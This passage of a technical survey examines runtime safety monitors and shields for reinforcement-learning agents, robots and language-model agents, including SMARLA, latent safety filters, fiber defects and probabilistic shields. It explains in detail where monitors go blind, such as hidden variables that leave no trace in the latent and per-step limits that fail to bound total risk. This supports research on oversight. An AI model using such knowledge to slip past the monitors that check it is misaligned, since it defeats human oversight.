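The training data are episodes that the researchers labelled as safe or unsafe. SMARLA turns each episode into a list with a 1 for every abstract state the agent visited and a 0 for every state it didn't visit. If there are five abstract states and the agent visits the second, the fourth and then the second again, the list is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The list doesn't record the order or number of visits.

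A random forest then learns to tell the safe lists from the unsafe ones. The forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the episodes. One tree might predict a violation if the agent has visited abstract states 4 and 5 but not 1. During a new episode, SMARLA updates the list after every step and averages the trees' predictions to estimate the probability of a violation, which takes a few milliseconds. SMARLA ignores any abstract state that is missing from the training data, although the researchers note that stopping the agent when it enters one would be more cautious.

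SMARLA raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval reaches 50%. The upper end is

p + 1.96σ/√m,

where p is the average prediction, σ is the standard deviation of the trees' predictions and m is the number of trees. With p = 0.44, σ = 0.4 and 100 trees, it is 0.44 + 0.08 = 0.52, so SMARLA raises an alarm. With 400 trees that disagreed just as much, it would be 0.48 and there would be no alarm, even though the situation is the same. The interval measures how precisely the forest has calculated its average, not how often its predictions are wrong, so it gives no guarantee like that of conformal calibration.

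### Tests on three simulated tasks

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on 1,000 new episodes of each of three tasks. In Cart-Pole, the agent has to balance a pole on a cart without moving the cart too far from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car has to build up momentum to climb the hill on its right without crossing the border on its left. In Highway Driving, a car has to avoid other vehicles on a three-lane road.

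| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 2,200 | 2,200 | 4,000 |
| Unsafe training episodes | 215 | 279 | 222 |
| Abstract states | 1,659 | 13,171 | 136 |
| Violations predicted | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
| False alarms in safe episodes | 11 of 901 | 2 of 868 | 46 of 941 |
| Average warning | 104 steps | 74 steps | 3 steps |
| Shortest warning | 67 steps | 57 steps | 1 step |

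The results for Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car are excellent, but these tasks may be unusually easy to predict. In their standard versions, nothing random happens after the start, and the agents' policies are also deterministic, so the starting state determines how the episode will end.

Highway Driving is harder, partly because the agent can observe other vehicles only within a certain range. SMARLA missed 19 collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have made slightly fewer mistakes (59 instead of 65), although a missed collision is usually worse than a false alarm. Zolfagharian and colleagues say the predictions come about halfway through an episode. That is roughly true of Highway Driving too, but the unsafe episodes there were so short that half an episode was only about three steps.

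The researchers also tried counting the visits to each abstract state. This made predictions late in a Highway Driving episode more accurate but increased the number of false alarms from 46 to 67.

### Dangers that don't affect the Q-values

The main weakness of this approach is that it represents the surroundings only through the rewards the agent expects. In all three tasks, a violation reduced the agent's reward, so the Q-values could reflect the danger. The tests don't measure how well SMARLA would predict harm that the reward function ignores, such as a cart knocking over a vase on its way to the goal.

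A danger can also be missing from the Q-values because the agent hasn't experienced it. Suppose the cart trained only on good floors and can't sense how slippery a floor is. With a block 3 m ahead, its Q-values are the same on a good floor and a slippery one, so both situations share an abstract state, although the cart can stop in time only on the good floor. The Q-values would change only when the cart failed to slow down, which would be too late to stop.

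Duan, He and colleagues (2025), in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, found a similar problem in a simulated roundabout. The agent's Q-values were about the same for familiar traffic as for new combinations of familiar road users, although the values for the new combinations were unreliable. Careful training can make the problem worse. If an agent never experiences unsafe outcomes, its Q-values don't explicitly separate safe behaviour from risky behaviour (*Safe-Support Q-Learning*, 2026). A shield that protects an agent throughout training could therefore leave a monitor like SMARLA with less information for predicting failures.

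Learned values can still help predict failures. In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a learned value fell by two to four standard deviations as a violation approached, on all nine tasks tested. In one navigation task, low values also coincided with hazards whose true positions the model was never given. Values for individual states were noisy, but their running average was more stable.

### Finding enough failures to learn from

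SMARLA learned from more than 200 unsafe episodes per task, which are easy to produce in a simulator but not with a real car. A well-trained agent also rarely fails, so running it at random yields few failures. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) pairs SMARLA with STARLA, a testing tool that uses evolutionary search to find episodes in which the agent fails. This makes better use of a limited number of simulation runs, but the failures still come from a simulator.

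*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a test on a physical robot. In a task with two cups, a monitor trained on at most 14 failures detected 8 of 14 failures, with one false alarm. It caught all six failures on the second cup but missed all four on the first, because those four attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise.

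The real robot's monitors had too few failures to learn from, and too few images of each one. Monitors trained on equally few failures from a simulator worked much better. The simulated robot kept going after something went wrong, so about 65% of the images in a failed run showed the failure. A human operator stopped the real robot after about two seconds, so only 9% to 14% of the images did.

### Early warnings from other signals

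Many newer robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations and have no Q-values, so their monitors need other signals. FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its proposed actions are unusually uncertain. It predicted 91% of failures. Alarms based on either signal alone came earlier but were more often false. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) goes further by predicting the consequences of the proposed action, which makes this kind of monitor more like a latent safety filter.

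Some reported successes may be due more to episode length than to the monitor. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared FIPER with a clock that uses no sensors and raises an alarm after a fixed time. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks, and on one of them it scored 97% to FIPER's 71%. In that task, successful runs stopped as soon as the robot succeeded, while every failed run continued to the time limit, so a long run was usually a failure.

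The clock never did significantly better than FIPER on a measure that rewards early alarms, so FIPER does more than track time. Tracking time can't explain SMARLA's results either, because its unsafe episodes ended at the violation, generally sooner than the safe ones.

Early prediction is also difficult for agents that use language models. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested five measures of uncertainty with AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Halfway through a run, none of the measures averaged above 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. The best one, the model's own stated confidence, reached 0.85 only when the run was complete.

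### What happens after the alarm

Zolfagharian and colleagues let every test episode continue after SMARLA's alarm so that they could check the prediction. Their results therefore show how much warning SMARLA gave, but not how many violations a driver or an emergency brake would have prevented in response.

A response can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the resulting change in the success rate as

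p·r − (1 − p)·b,

where p is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of those failures that the intervention rescues and b is the share of successes that it spoils. In a pilot test with simulated household tasks, a language-model agent failed 89% of the time, and the estimates were r = 12% and b = 56%. The formula gives 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, an improvement of about 4.5 percentage points. If the agent failed only 40% of the time, the same intervention would lower its success rate by about 29 points.

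One failure predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, but using it to interrupt a model on a question-answering test reduced the model's success rate from 64% to 38%. Each intervention simply undid the last action or added a warning message. A physical fallback such as braking has different drawbacks, but they must also be weighed against the failures it prevents.

*AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tested a more capable fallback for a simulated robot arm. A small network reads the internal activations of a weak policy, and when it predicts failure, a stronger policy takes over. The weak policy alone failed in 646 of 700 episodes. AEGIS rescued 10.1% of these. Switching at random times rescued 5.1%, with the stronger policy in control for about the same share of steps. The timing of the alarm clearly mattered, but about nine in ten failures remained. The rescue rate also doesn't count any successful episodes that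 switching might have turned into failures.

### Rules written by hand

Engineers can instead write rules that define the events a monitor should prevent. *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, presents a tool for this called WiseML. Each rule can refer separately to the perceived surroundings, the agent's state and the proposed action. One rule forbids moving forward when water is directly ahead, and another requires the agent to turn on the light before entering a room. WiseML can block an action that would break a rule, replace it with one the designer chose, or only reduce the agent's reward.

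The researchers tested WiseML on 150 randomly generated grids, with ten training runs on each. The agent with the monitor never stepped into the water. Without the monitor, even agents that eventually learned the task died thousands of times per run on average. These results depend on the agent perceiving the water correctly.

Unlike SMARLA, such a monitor needs no examples of failure, and it can prevent harms that the agent's reward ignores. But it covers only the dangers someone thought to write down. The water rule is easy to write because the danger is always one step away, whereas a rule against driving into a block would stop the cart too late unless an engineer worked out the braking distance and included it. A shield's backward search accounts for braking distance automatically, but it needs a model of how the cart moves.

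*ProbGuard* (2025) monitors language-model agents using abstract states defined by written conditions from the safety rule, so an engineer can read what each state means. It learns from past runs how the agent moves between these states, then calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. Users set the lowest acceptable probability and choose whether the agent should stop, ask a person or make a new plan when the probability falls below it.

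## Does the representation keep what safety depends on?

Every monitor works from a reduced representation of the environment, such as a state in a shield's model, a lidar scan, a latent or a set of Q-values. If two situations have the same representation, the monitor gives the same verdict on an action in both, even when the action is safe in one and dangerous in the other. A monitor therefore can't react to a feature that its representation drops, however well engineers train its later components.

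A fiber is the set of all states that an encoder maps to the same latent value. Suppose the cart's encoder keeps the speed and the gap to the block but drops the floor's grip. With a gap of 4.5 m, holding 2 m/s for another half second is safe on the good floor but hazardous on the slippery one, yet both states lie on the same fiber. The monitor therefore either accepts the action on both floors and misses the hazard on the slippery one, or rejects it on both and blocks a safe action on the good one.

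The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls this problem state aliasing and gives three causes. The observation may not contain the feature, the model may compress it away, or the model may fail to combine the observation with earlier ones. The remedy depends on the cause. A second encoder can recover a feature that the first one dropped from an image, but not one that the image never contained.

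### A failure that leaves no trace

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, constructed a system that becomes more and more dangerous while its latent stays the same. It has two variables:

dx₁/dt = u + cx₂ and dx₂/dt = bx₁ − ax₂,

where u is the controller's input. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂. The true safety is h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂, where ℓ is a positive constant, and the system is unsafe when h is negative.

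The failure occurs when c is 0 and a is negative, so that x₂ grows by itself and never affects x₁. In one example, a = −1, ℓ = 0.5 and the controller does nothing. Two runs start with x₁ = 0, one with x₂ = 0 and the other with x₂ = 0.1.

| Time | Latent in both runs | Safety h, first run | Safety h, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 s | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 s | 0 | 1 | −1.7 |
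| 6 s | 0 | 1 | −19 |

The latent model predicts dx₁/dt = u, which is exactly right, so its prediction error is always zero. A monitor that reads only latents and inputs receives identical records from the two runs, so it must treat them alike even if it remembers the whole history. Cao and Bansal's filter, which becomes more cautious as prediction errors grow, doesn't help because there are no errors.

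The proof requires the hidden variable to leave no trace in the latent, to grow by itself and to reduce safety without limit. Changing any one of these makes some protection possible:

- If x₂ affects x₁, a monitor can calculate it as (dx₁/dt − u)/c. With c = 0.01, however, this multiplies any error in the measured rate by 100.
- If a is positive, x₂ stays within a limited range as long as x₁ does.
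- If the harm levels off, as in h = 1 − x₁ − ℓ tanh(x₂), the filter can assume the worst value of x₂ and keep x₁ at or below 1 − ℓ.

The result proves that such failures are possible but not that they are common. A learned encoder may retain some trace of a dropped variable, and the paper leaves open how large and clean that trace must be for a monitor to use it.

### Two margins for a latent guarantee

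When the hidden variable stays within limits, a latent filter can still guarantee safety if it keeps enough distance from danger. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives how much distance the latent model's errors require. Let φ(z) be a control barrier function on the latent z, with steepest slope L, and let α set how quickly the filter allows φ to fall. If the latent's true rate of change never differs from the model's prediction by more than γ, φ can fall no lower than −σ, where σ = Lγ/α.

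Their guarantee also requires the filter to avoid every latent value that at least one unsafe state maps to. In the two-variable system, that rules out every latent value, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Mootz and colleagues replace this all-or-nothing requirement with a second margin, the fiber defect D(z). They pick a reference state on each fiber, and D(z) measures how much less safe the other reachable states on that fiber can be. When the cart is moving at 2 m/s with a gap of 3 m, the safety value is 1 m on the good floor and −1 m on the slippery one. If the good-floor state is the reference, the fiber defect is 2 m.

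The resulting bound on the true safety is

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(σ + D̄),

where D̄ is the largest defect on any fiber the system can reach. It holds under three conditions:

1. The barrier condition holds on the latent model, the model's error has a known limit, and the system starts with φ at or above −σ.
2. The fiber defect has a finite limit.
3. φ never exceeds the true safety of the reference state.

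In the proof, the first condition keeps φ from falling below −σ, the third makes the reference state at least as safe as φ indicates, and the actual state can be less safe than the reference by at most D. Since the final bound is negative, it allows some failures. To rule them out, designers have to raise the level that the filter enforces by σ + D̄ and check that the barrier condition still holds there.

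The researchers illustrated the defect by keeping x₁ at 0.5 and varying a, with b = 1, ℓ = 0.5 and x₂ starting anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent barrier, φ = 1 − x₁, stayed at 0.5 in every case.

| a | Upper limit of x₂ | Fiber defect | Lower limit of true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | None | Infinite | None |

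For linear systems, engineers can check for the worst case before training by working out which motions the encoder doesn't capture and which of those grow on their own. If safety depends on any of these growing motions, no continuous function of the latent can certify safety. Otherwise, the defect is finite. The result assumes that the part of the state that the encoder captures stays bounded, and it doesn't cover motions that neither grow nor decay.

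### Abstractions written by hand

The analysis by Lutkus and colleagues applies to both learned and hand-written encoders, so it also applies to a shield's safety abstraction. Each set of situations that the abstraction represents identically is a fiber. The abstraction can leave out a drone's delivery address without harm, but if it leaves out the floor's grip, safe and unsafe situations end up on the same fiber.

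Accurate predictions don't reveal such a mistake. Suppose an engineer wants to balance a pole on a cart and describes the system only by the pole's angle and how fast it changes. In a model without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is, so future values of these two quantities can be predicted perfectly without knowing the cart's position. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with identical pole movements on a track that extends 2 m either side of the centre. In one run the cart left the track after 1.8 seconds, and in the other it left at the opposite end after 9 seconds.

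An engineer who writes an abstraction knows what it leaves out, and can account for a missing feature such as grip by including every outcome it could lead to. With a learned latent representation, the engineer has no list of the features that were dropped. SMARLA's abstract states have the same problem, because engineers choose how finely to round the Q-values but not which dangers affect them.

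### Dangers that the camera doesn't show

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used a real robot arm to test what happens when the observations lack a safety-relevant feature. They distinguish an estimation gap, where the robot can't tell whether it is breaking the safety rule now, from a prediction gap, where it can recognise a failure that has happened but can't predict it beforehand.

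In a test of an estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. The nominal policy left the pan where it was, so the filter had to make the arm lift it. A filter with only a colour camera failed to do this in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera succeeded in all 20.

A simulation suggests how the fallback policy goes wrong. A vehicle heats up while it is in a hot area, but colour images show the damage only after it leaves. With colour images alone, the fallback policy learned to stop inside the hot area, where no image would show a failure. With infrared images, it drove out before the vehicle overheated.

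In the wax experiment, the failure labels trained the whole world model, not just the classifier. Training an encoder on failure labels is therefore not enough if the images don't show the difference between safe and dangerous situations.

In the test of the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. More than five spilled grains counted as a failure. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the motions that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger made this mistake once.

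### Measuring what an observation reveals

Kim and colleagues propose mutual information as a test for estimation gaps. The score I(Y; X)/H(Y) is the share of the uncertainty about the safety label Y that the observation X removes. It is 0 if the observation gives no information about the label and 1 if it determines the label. The table compares this score with the accuracy of a simple classifier. The table's second sensor is the infrared camera for the wax and the touch sensor for the rice.

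| Observation | Wax: score | Wax: accuracy | Rice: score | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 0.962 | 99.4% |
| Second sensor | 0.801 | 96.9% | 0.221 | 83.8% |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 0.968 | 99.5% |

The colour camera's score of 0.221 suggests that it is inadequate for the wax, despite its 87% accuracy. Accuracy is misleading here because most of the images are safe, so a classifier can be accurate while rarely predicting danger. When safe and unsafe images count equally, the colour camera's accuracy falls to 62.6%.

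The researchers estimate the score by training a linear classifier on the encoder's output, so information in a form that this classifier can't use counts as missing. The wax scores also rest on very little data, since only a tenth of 40 recordings was available for the final evaluation.

The rice results show why one test isn't enough. The colour camera scores 0.962 because it can see rice on the plate, even though it can't see whether the bottle is full. Engineers can find prediction gaps only by letting the world model predict several steps ahead and comparing its predictions with what happened.

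### Remedies that make the filter more cautious

A robot may have to work without the extra sensor, for example because infrared cameras are too expensive to install on every arm. Kim and colleagues therefore trained another world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. The filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The model apparently learned in training that lifting the pan cools the wax, but colour images still couldn't show the temperature, so the filter intervened early. On the infrared brightness scale, where 0.75 counts as overheating, it intervened at 0.52 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The filter with an infrared camera intervened at 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

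For the rice, the researchers used conformal calibration with a target miss rate of 12%. The colour-only filter then had to refuse any motion with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could use a threshold of 24%. The table gives the share of 50 trials in which each filter let the robot pour.

| | Full bottle (a spill) | Empty bottle (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
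| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters let through the same share of spills, close to the target. The colour-only filter did so by refusing almost everything, including 82% of harmless motions. Calibration can make a poorly informed monitor safe enough, but it can't supply missing information, such as whether the bottle is full.

### Features that the encoder drops

An encoder can also lose information that the camera captures clearly. Many world models learn by predicting their own next latent, which rewards them for keeping predictable features rather than dangerous ones. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that an encoder can achieve the best possible score on this training objective while dropping every unstable feature.

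Suppose one variable doubles at each step and another halves. An encoder that keeps only the halving variable can predict its next latent perfectly. Developers usually add a training term that keeps the latents spread out, so that the encoder can't give every image the same latent. This term doesn't stop the encoder from dropping the doubling variable, because the halving variable can provide all the spread required.

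Toso and colleagues propose training the model to infer the robot's actions from the first and last latents of a short sequence. For linear systems, they prove that a model that does this perfectly must keep every feature that the actions can change within that sequence. In a simulated cart-pole task, a simple linear controller failed in all ten trials with the usual training and succeeded in all ten with the new training. More elaborate planners succeeded in nearly every trial with either kind of training, so the usual latents still contained some information about the pole.

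The proof doesn't cover features that the robot's actions can't change, such as a block fixed to the floor. Such a block also affects the motion of the ball or cart only on contact, so a model that ignores it will usually predict that motion well.

### Three places for the safety labels

The maze study by Mootz and colleagues uses the world model of Toso and colleagues to test what happens to a fixed block. In each episode, the block stands in one of the maze's seven open cells, and only the camera image shows which one. The study compares three ways to use labels that mark actions as safe or hazardous:

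- **After the world model.** The world model trains without labels, and a classifier learns to predict them from its latent, the planner latent.
- **Inside the world model.** The world model also learns to predict the labels, so the planner and the filter can share a jointly trained latent.
- **Beside the world model.** A separate encoder learns from the labels alone and produces a safety latent for the filter. The planner keeps using the original world model.

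The dataset contains 3,000 recorded episodes of 60 random actions each. Each action is five pushes on the ball, and the fallback is to brake. The labels mark an action as a hazard if the pushes, or the braking after them, make the ball touch the block or a wall. About 17% of the recorded actions were hazards.

### Counting the overlap

Two camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent, so recorded data can't show directly which states share a fiber. The researchers instead sorted latents by similarity into 100 groups and actions into nine, which gives 900 combinations, or cells. The overlap is the fraction of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

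Suppose that, of 100 safe transitions, 50 are in a cell without hazards, 30 share a cell with one hazard, and 20 share a cell with ten hazards. The overlap is then 50%.

The overlap is also the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter can refuse if it gives one verdict per cell and accepts no recorded hazard. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a recorded hazard, including the safe transitions in those cells, but it does not have to refuse any other cell.

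A trained classifier doesn't have to follow this rule, because it can label transitions in the same cell differently. The overlap also depends on how finely the researchers divide the data. With 96,000 training transitions, a cell holds about 107 on average, and a single hazardous transition makes all the safe ones in its cell count against the encoder. The comparison between encoders is therefore more informative than any single value.

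The second test used 600 of the scene pairs in which moving the block turns a safe push into a hazard. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the hazard and accepts the safe action. The table gives these results and those of classifiers calibrated to miss 2% of hazards. Block hazards are hazards that would be safe without the block.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
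| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs in one cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

The planner latent kept almost no information about the block's position. Moving the block changed this latent by about 0.001% of the typical distance between two hazard scenes, compared with 1% for the jointly trained latent and 88% for the safety latent. The filter on the planner latent rejected both actions in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116.

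All three filters came close to the 2% target, but the filter on the planner latent accepted about one in seven block hazards. The target is an average over all hazards, and block hazards are a small minority, so a filter that does well near the walls can come close to the target even if it misses most block hazards. Engineers who calibrate a monitor should check the miss rate for each kind of hazard.

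The separate encoder roughly halved the false refusals, but information about the block can't explain the whole reduction. A classifier given the exact positions of the ball and the block still refused 26% of safe actions, more than the filter on the safety latent. The planner latent also led to far fewer refusals than the ball's four numbers alone (30% against 56%), although its filter separated none of the scene pairs. A good representation evidently also makes the same information easier for a small classifier to use.

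The advantage depends on how strict the filter is. When Mootz and colleagues allowed 20% of hazards through, all three filters blocked about 4% of safe actions.

### Steering the ball with each filter

The planner then steered the ball with each filter in turn. In 109 of the 150 episodes, the block didn't stand between the ball and its goal. The first three columns cover those 109 episodes, and the last two cover all 150. "Stopped" means that the ball reached neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions.

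| Filter | Braked at least once | Stopped | Reached the goal | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact state, including the block | 50% | 22% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 79% | 61% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 81% | 68% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 57% | 22% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

With the safety latent, the ball reached its goal as often as without a filter, and collisions fell from 48% of episodes to 7%. The other two latents had even fewer collisions (4% and 1%), mainly because their filters kept the ball from going anywhere. In this test, the safety latent best balanced reaching the goal with avoiding collisions.

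The differences in block collisions are too small to mean much, since 1% of 150 episodes is one or two episodes. The 2% target also doesn't apply here, because the calibration used random actions and the planner's actions weren't random.

### Does a monitor need its own encoder?

The maze study shows that a world model can fail to represent a plainly visible obstacle, and that adding safety labels to its training doesn't always fix this. It can't show that shared latents generally fail, because it tested only one maze, one kind of world model and one weight for the safety labels, with a single training run for each of the two shared latents. The separate encoder also had a different architecture and a much smaller latent (20 numbers instead of 192), so the placement of the labels wasn't the only difference.

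In other experiments, a shared latent did keep what safety depended on. Mootz and colleagues trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole, half of them with an extra objective for preserving the cart's position. The objective reduced the typical error in recovering the position from 13.9 cm to 0.6 cm, and the median estimate of the fiber defect from 0.80 to 0.03. The latents remained just as good for controlling the cart. The latent model's error did not reflect the improvement and was slightly higher on average for the better encoders.

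The cart task was easier than the maze because the encoders received the cart's exact state instead of images. The extra objective was also to predict the position itself, and it had ten times the weight of the objective for predicting the latent's motion. In the maze, the world model had to learn from yes-or-no labels with a weight of one.

Agrawal and colleagues also found useful information in a shared latent, but their filter needed a projector to pick out the relevant features. With safe and unsafe states weighted equally, the filter classified 94.2% of states correctly with the projector and 75.5% without it. The projector learned from labels of the car's position. When the researchers gave the filter the projector's output in place of the full latent, the share of starting states from which the fallback policy kept the car safe fell from 92.4% to 50.4%, because the projector had dropped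 the car's heading.

A separate safety encoder has the same risk, because its training doesn't reward keeping information that its labels don't depend on. If the labels mark only present collisions, the encoder may learn to ignore speed and direction. The maze labels avoided this by covering both the action and the braking afterwards. The training data also matter. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), a safety representation helped an agent more when it was trained on the experience of many earlier policies than on that of the current policy alone.

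The first latent safety filter, which had to steer a car round a disc, offers little evidence on whether a latent representation keeps what safety depends on. It did nearly as well as a filter given the car's exact position, but Nakamura and colleagues always put the disc in the same place, so the latent didn't need to record the disc's position.

Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence for separate encoders in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*. They compared six encoders on three simulated tasks, first with each encoder unchanged and then after training it further for safety. The extra training changes the latents, so the original world model can no longer use them, and the monitor in effect gets its own encoder. This training reduced the number of violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. For the encoder that did best overall, the table gives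 the average number of time steps per episode that the robot spent in violation, with the success rate in brackets.

| Task | No filter | Unchanged encoder | Encoder trained for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid puts an apple in a bowl | 4.98 (36%) | 1.28 (34%) | 0.42 (44%) |
| Car avoids two obstacles | 8.18 (98%) | 4.96 (98%) | 0.60 (98%) |
| Car crosses an area with hazards | 61.06 (100%) | 48.62 (44%) | 30.68 (26%) |

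The first two tasks support training an encoder for safety, because violations fell without any loss of success. In the third, the filter may just have become more cautious. Tabbara and colleagues didn't set the filters to the same miss rate, so their results don't distinguish the effect of better information from that of greater caution. They also didn't test a world model trained with safety labels and used by both the planner and the filter.

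A decisive experiment would give the shared and separate encoders the same architecture and size, train each several times and vary the weight of the safety labels. It would cover several kinds of world model, including some that learn to reconstruct the whole image. It would calibrate every filter to the same miss rate for each type of hazard, then test it on scene pairs and on a physical robot. If a shared encoder with heavily weighted labels distinguished the scenes in each pair as well as a separate encoder did, and the planner still reached its goals, a second encoder would be unnecessary. If the planner got worse whenever the latent kept information about the block, engineers would have good reason to give the monitor its own encoder.

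## Can a monitor stop unsafe actions without blocking safe ones?

A monitor may block safe actions even if its representation of the environment includes everything that matters. When a safety rule tolerates some risk, whether an action is acceptable can depend on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose, which the monitor can't observe. A rule that tolerates no risk avoids this problem, so a monitor can in principle stop every unsafe action without blocking any safe ones.

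### Rules that allow no risk

The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can always avoid failure. If a rule forbids failure altogether, a shield blocks only the actions that could lead out of this region. Every state outside it carries some chance of failure, so a policy that never fails stays inside, and the shield allows everything that policy does. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, express this as two guarantees: the shield makes every policy safe, and it leaves every already safe policy unchanged.

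*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that such a monitor also does not reduce reward in the long run. Its "perfect" filter allows every action that keeps the system in the largest possible safe set and replaces every other action with a safe one. The paper treats the filter as part of the environment, so the agent receives the reward for whatever action the filter carries out. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments then also converges in the filtered one. The resulting policy, run with the same filter, gets as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

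In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, the filtered agents never broke the safety rule during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents. The theorem covers only final performance, so learning may still take longer. It also requires the filter to use the largest safe set, because a smaller one can block the best route. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend training and running the agent with the most permissive filter available.

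### A limit on each step doesn't limit the total

The probabilistic shields described earlier limit the risk of each decision. Heck and colleagues use a small model to show why this doesn't limit the total risk.

One can picture the model as a robot that passes through two doorways. It can go through each one slowly, with no risk, or fast, with a 10% risk of collision. It then has to cross a busy corridor, where the risk is 10% whatever it does. The rule allows a total risk of 20%.

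If the robot goes fast through the first doorway and is careful afterwards, its risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. At the second doorway, the risk of going fast is again 0.19. Both values are below 0.2, so a shield that checks each decision separately allows the robot to go fast each time. But a robot that goes fast through both doorways has a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271.

The shield calculates each action's risk by assuming the agent will be as careful as possible from then on, but the agent's next action may be less careful. By then, the shield no longer counts the earlier risk, because the agent has survived it. With 20 such doorways, a robot that always went fast would collide in 89% of runs without the shield ever intervening.

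### Why no shield can do both

A shield can solve the doorway problem by recording the risks the robot has taken, but no record of the past can solve the next problem. Heck and colleagues use that problem to prove that some environments have no shield that is both safe and fully permissive.

Suppose the wind carries a drone into either a north or a south street, each with probability 0.5. In either street, the drone can take a detour or a shortcut through a no-fly zone. Entering the zone counts as a failure, and the rule allows failure in at most half of all flights.

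| Policy | Flights that enter the zone | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in the north street only | 50% | Yes |
| Shortcut in the south street only | 50% | Yes |
| Shortcut in both streets | 100% | No |

A fully permissive shield must not interfere with the "north only" policy, so it must allow the shortcut in the north street. For the same reason, it must allow the shortcut in the south street. But then it also allows the policy that takes both shortcuts, which breaks the rule on every flight. If the shield blocks either shortcut to prevent this, it interferes with a safe policy.

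When the drone is in the north street, the "north only" policy and the reckless policy have done the same things so far and propose the same next action. They differ only in what they would have done in the south street, so a perfect model or a faster computer wouldn't help the monitor tell the two apart.

The numbers in the example have to be exact. Taking both shortcuts makes failure certain, so the probabilities of the two streets add up to 1, and each shortcut alone stays within the limit only if both streets have a probability of 0.5. But the theorem holds for every limit between 0 and 1. For a limit of 10%, for example, the example works if the drone reaches the fork in only 20% of flights and is safe in the rest.

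### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can always give both guarantees, Heck and colleagues designed several that give up part of one. Their optimistic shield acts as if the agent would have been as safe as possible on every path it didn't take. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken:

extra risk = Σₖ Pₖ · (risk of the choice at step k − lowest possible risk at step k),

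where Pₖ is the probability of reaching step k in this way. The shield allows a choice as long as the sum doesn't exceed the limit minus the lowest risk possible from the start.

For the doorways, this allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Going fast through the first doorway uses 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09. Going fast through the second as well would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and exceed the allowance, so the shield blocks it. At the drone's fork, either shortcut uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is exactly the allowance. The optimistic shield therefore allows both shortcuts and does not block the reckless policy.

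The pessimistic shield assumes the agent would be as dangerous as possible everywhere else, and credits it with any reduction in the highest possible risk. For the doorways, that risk starts at 0.271, and the robot needs a credit of 0.071 before it may take a risk. Going slowly through the first doorway lowers the highest possible risk to 0.19, a credit of 0.081, so the robot may go fast through the second.

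| First doorway, second doorway | Total risk | Limit on each step | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
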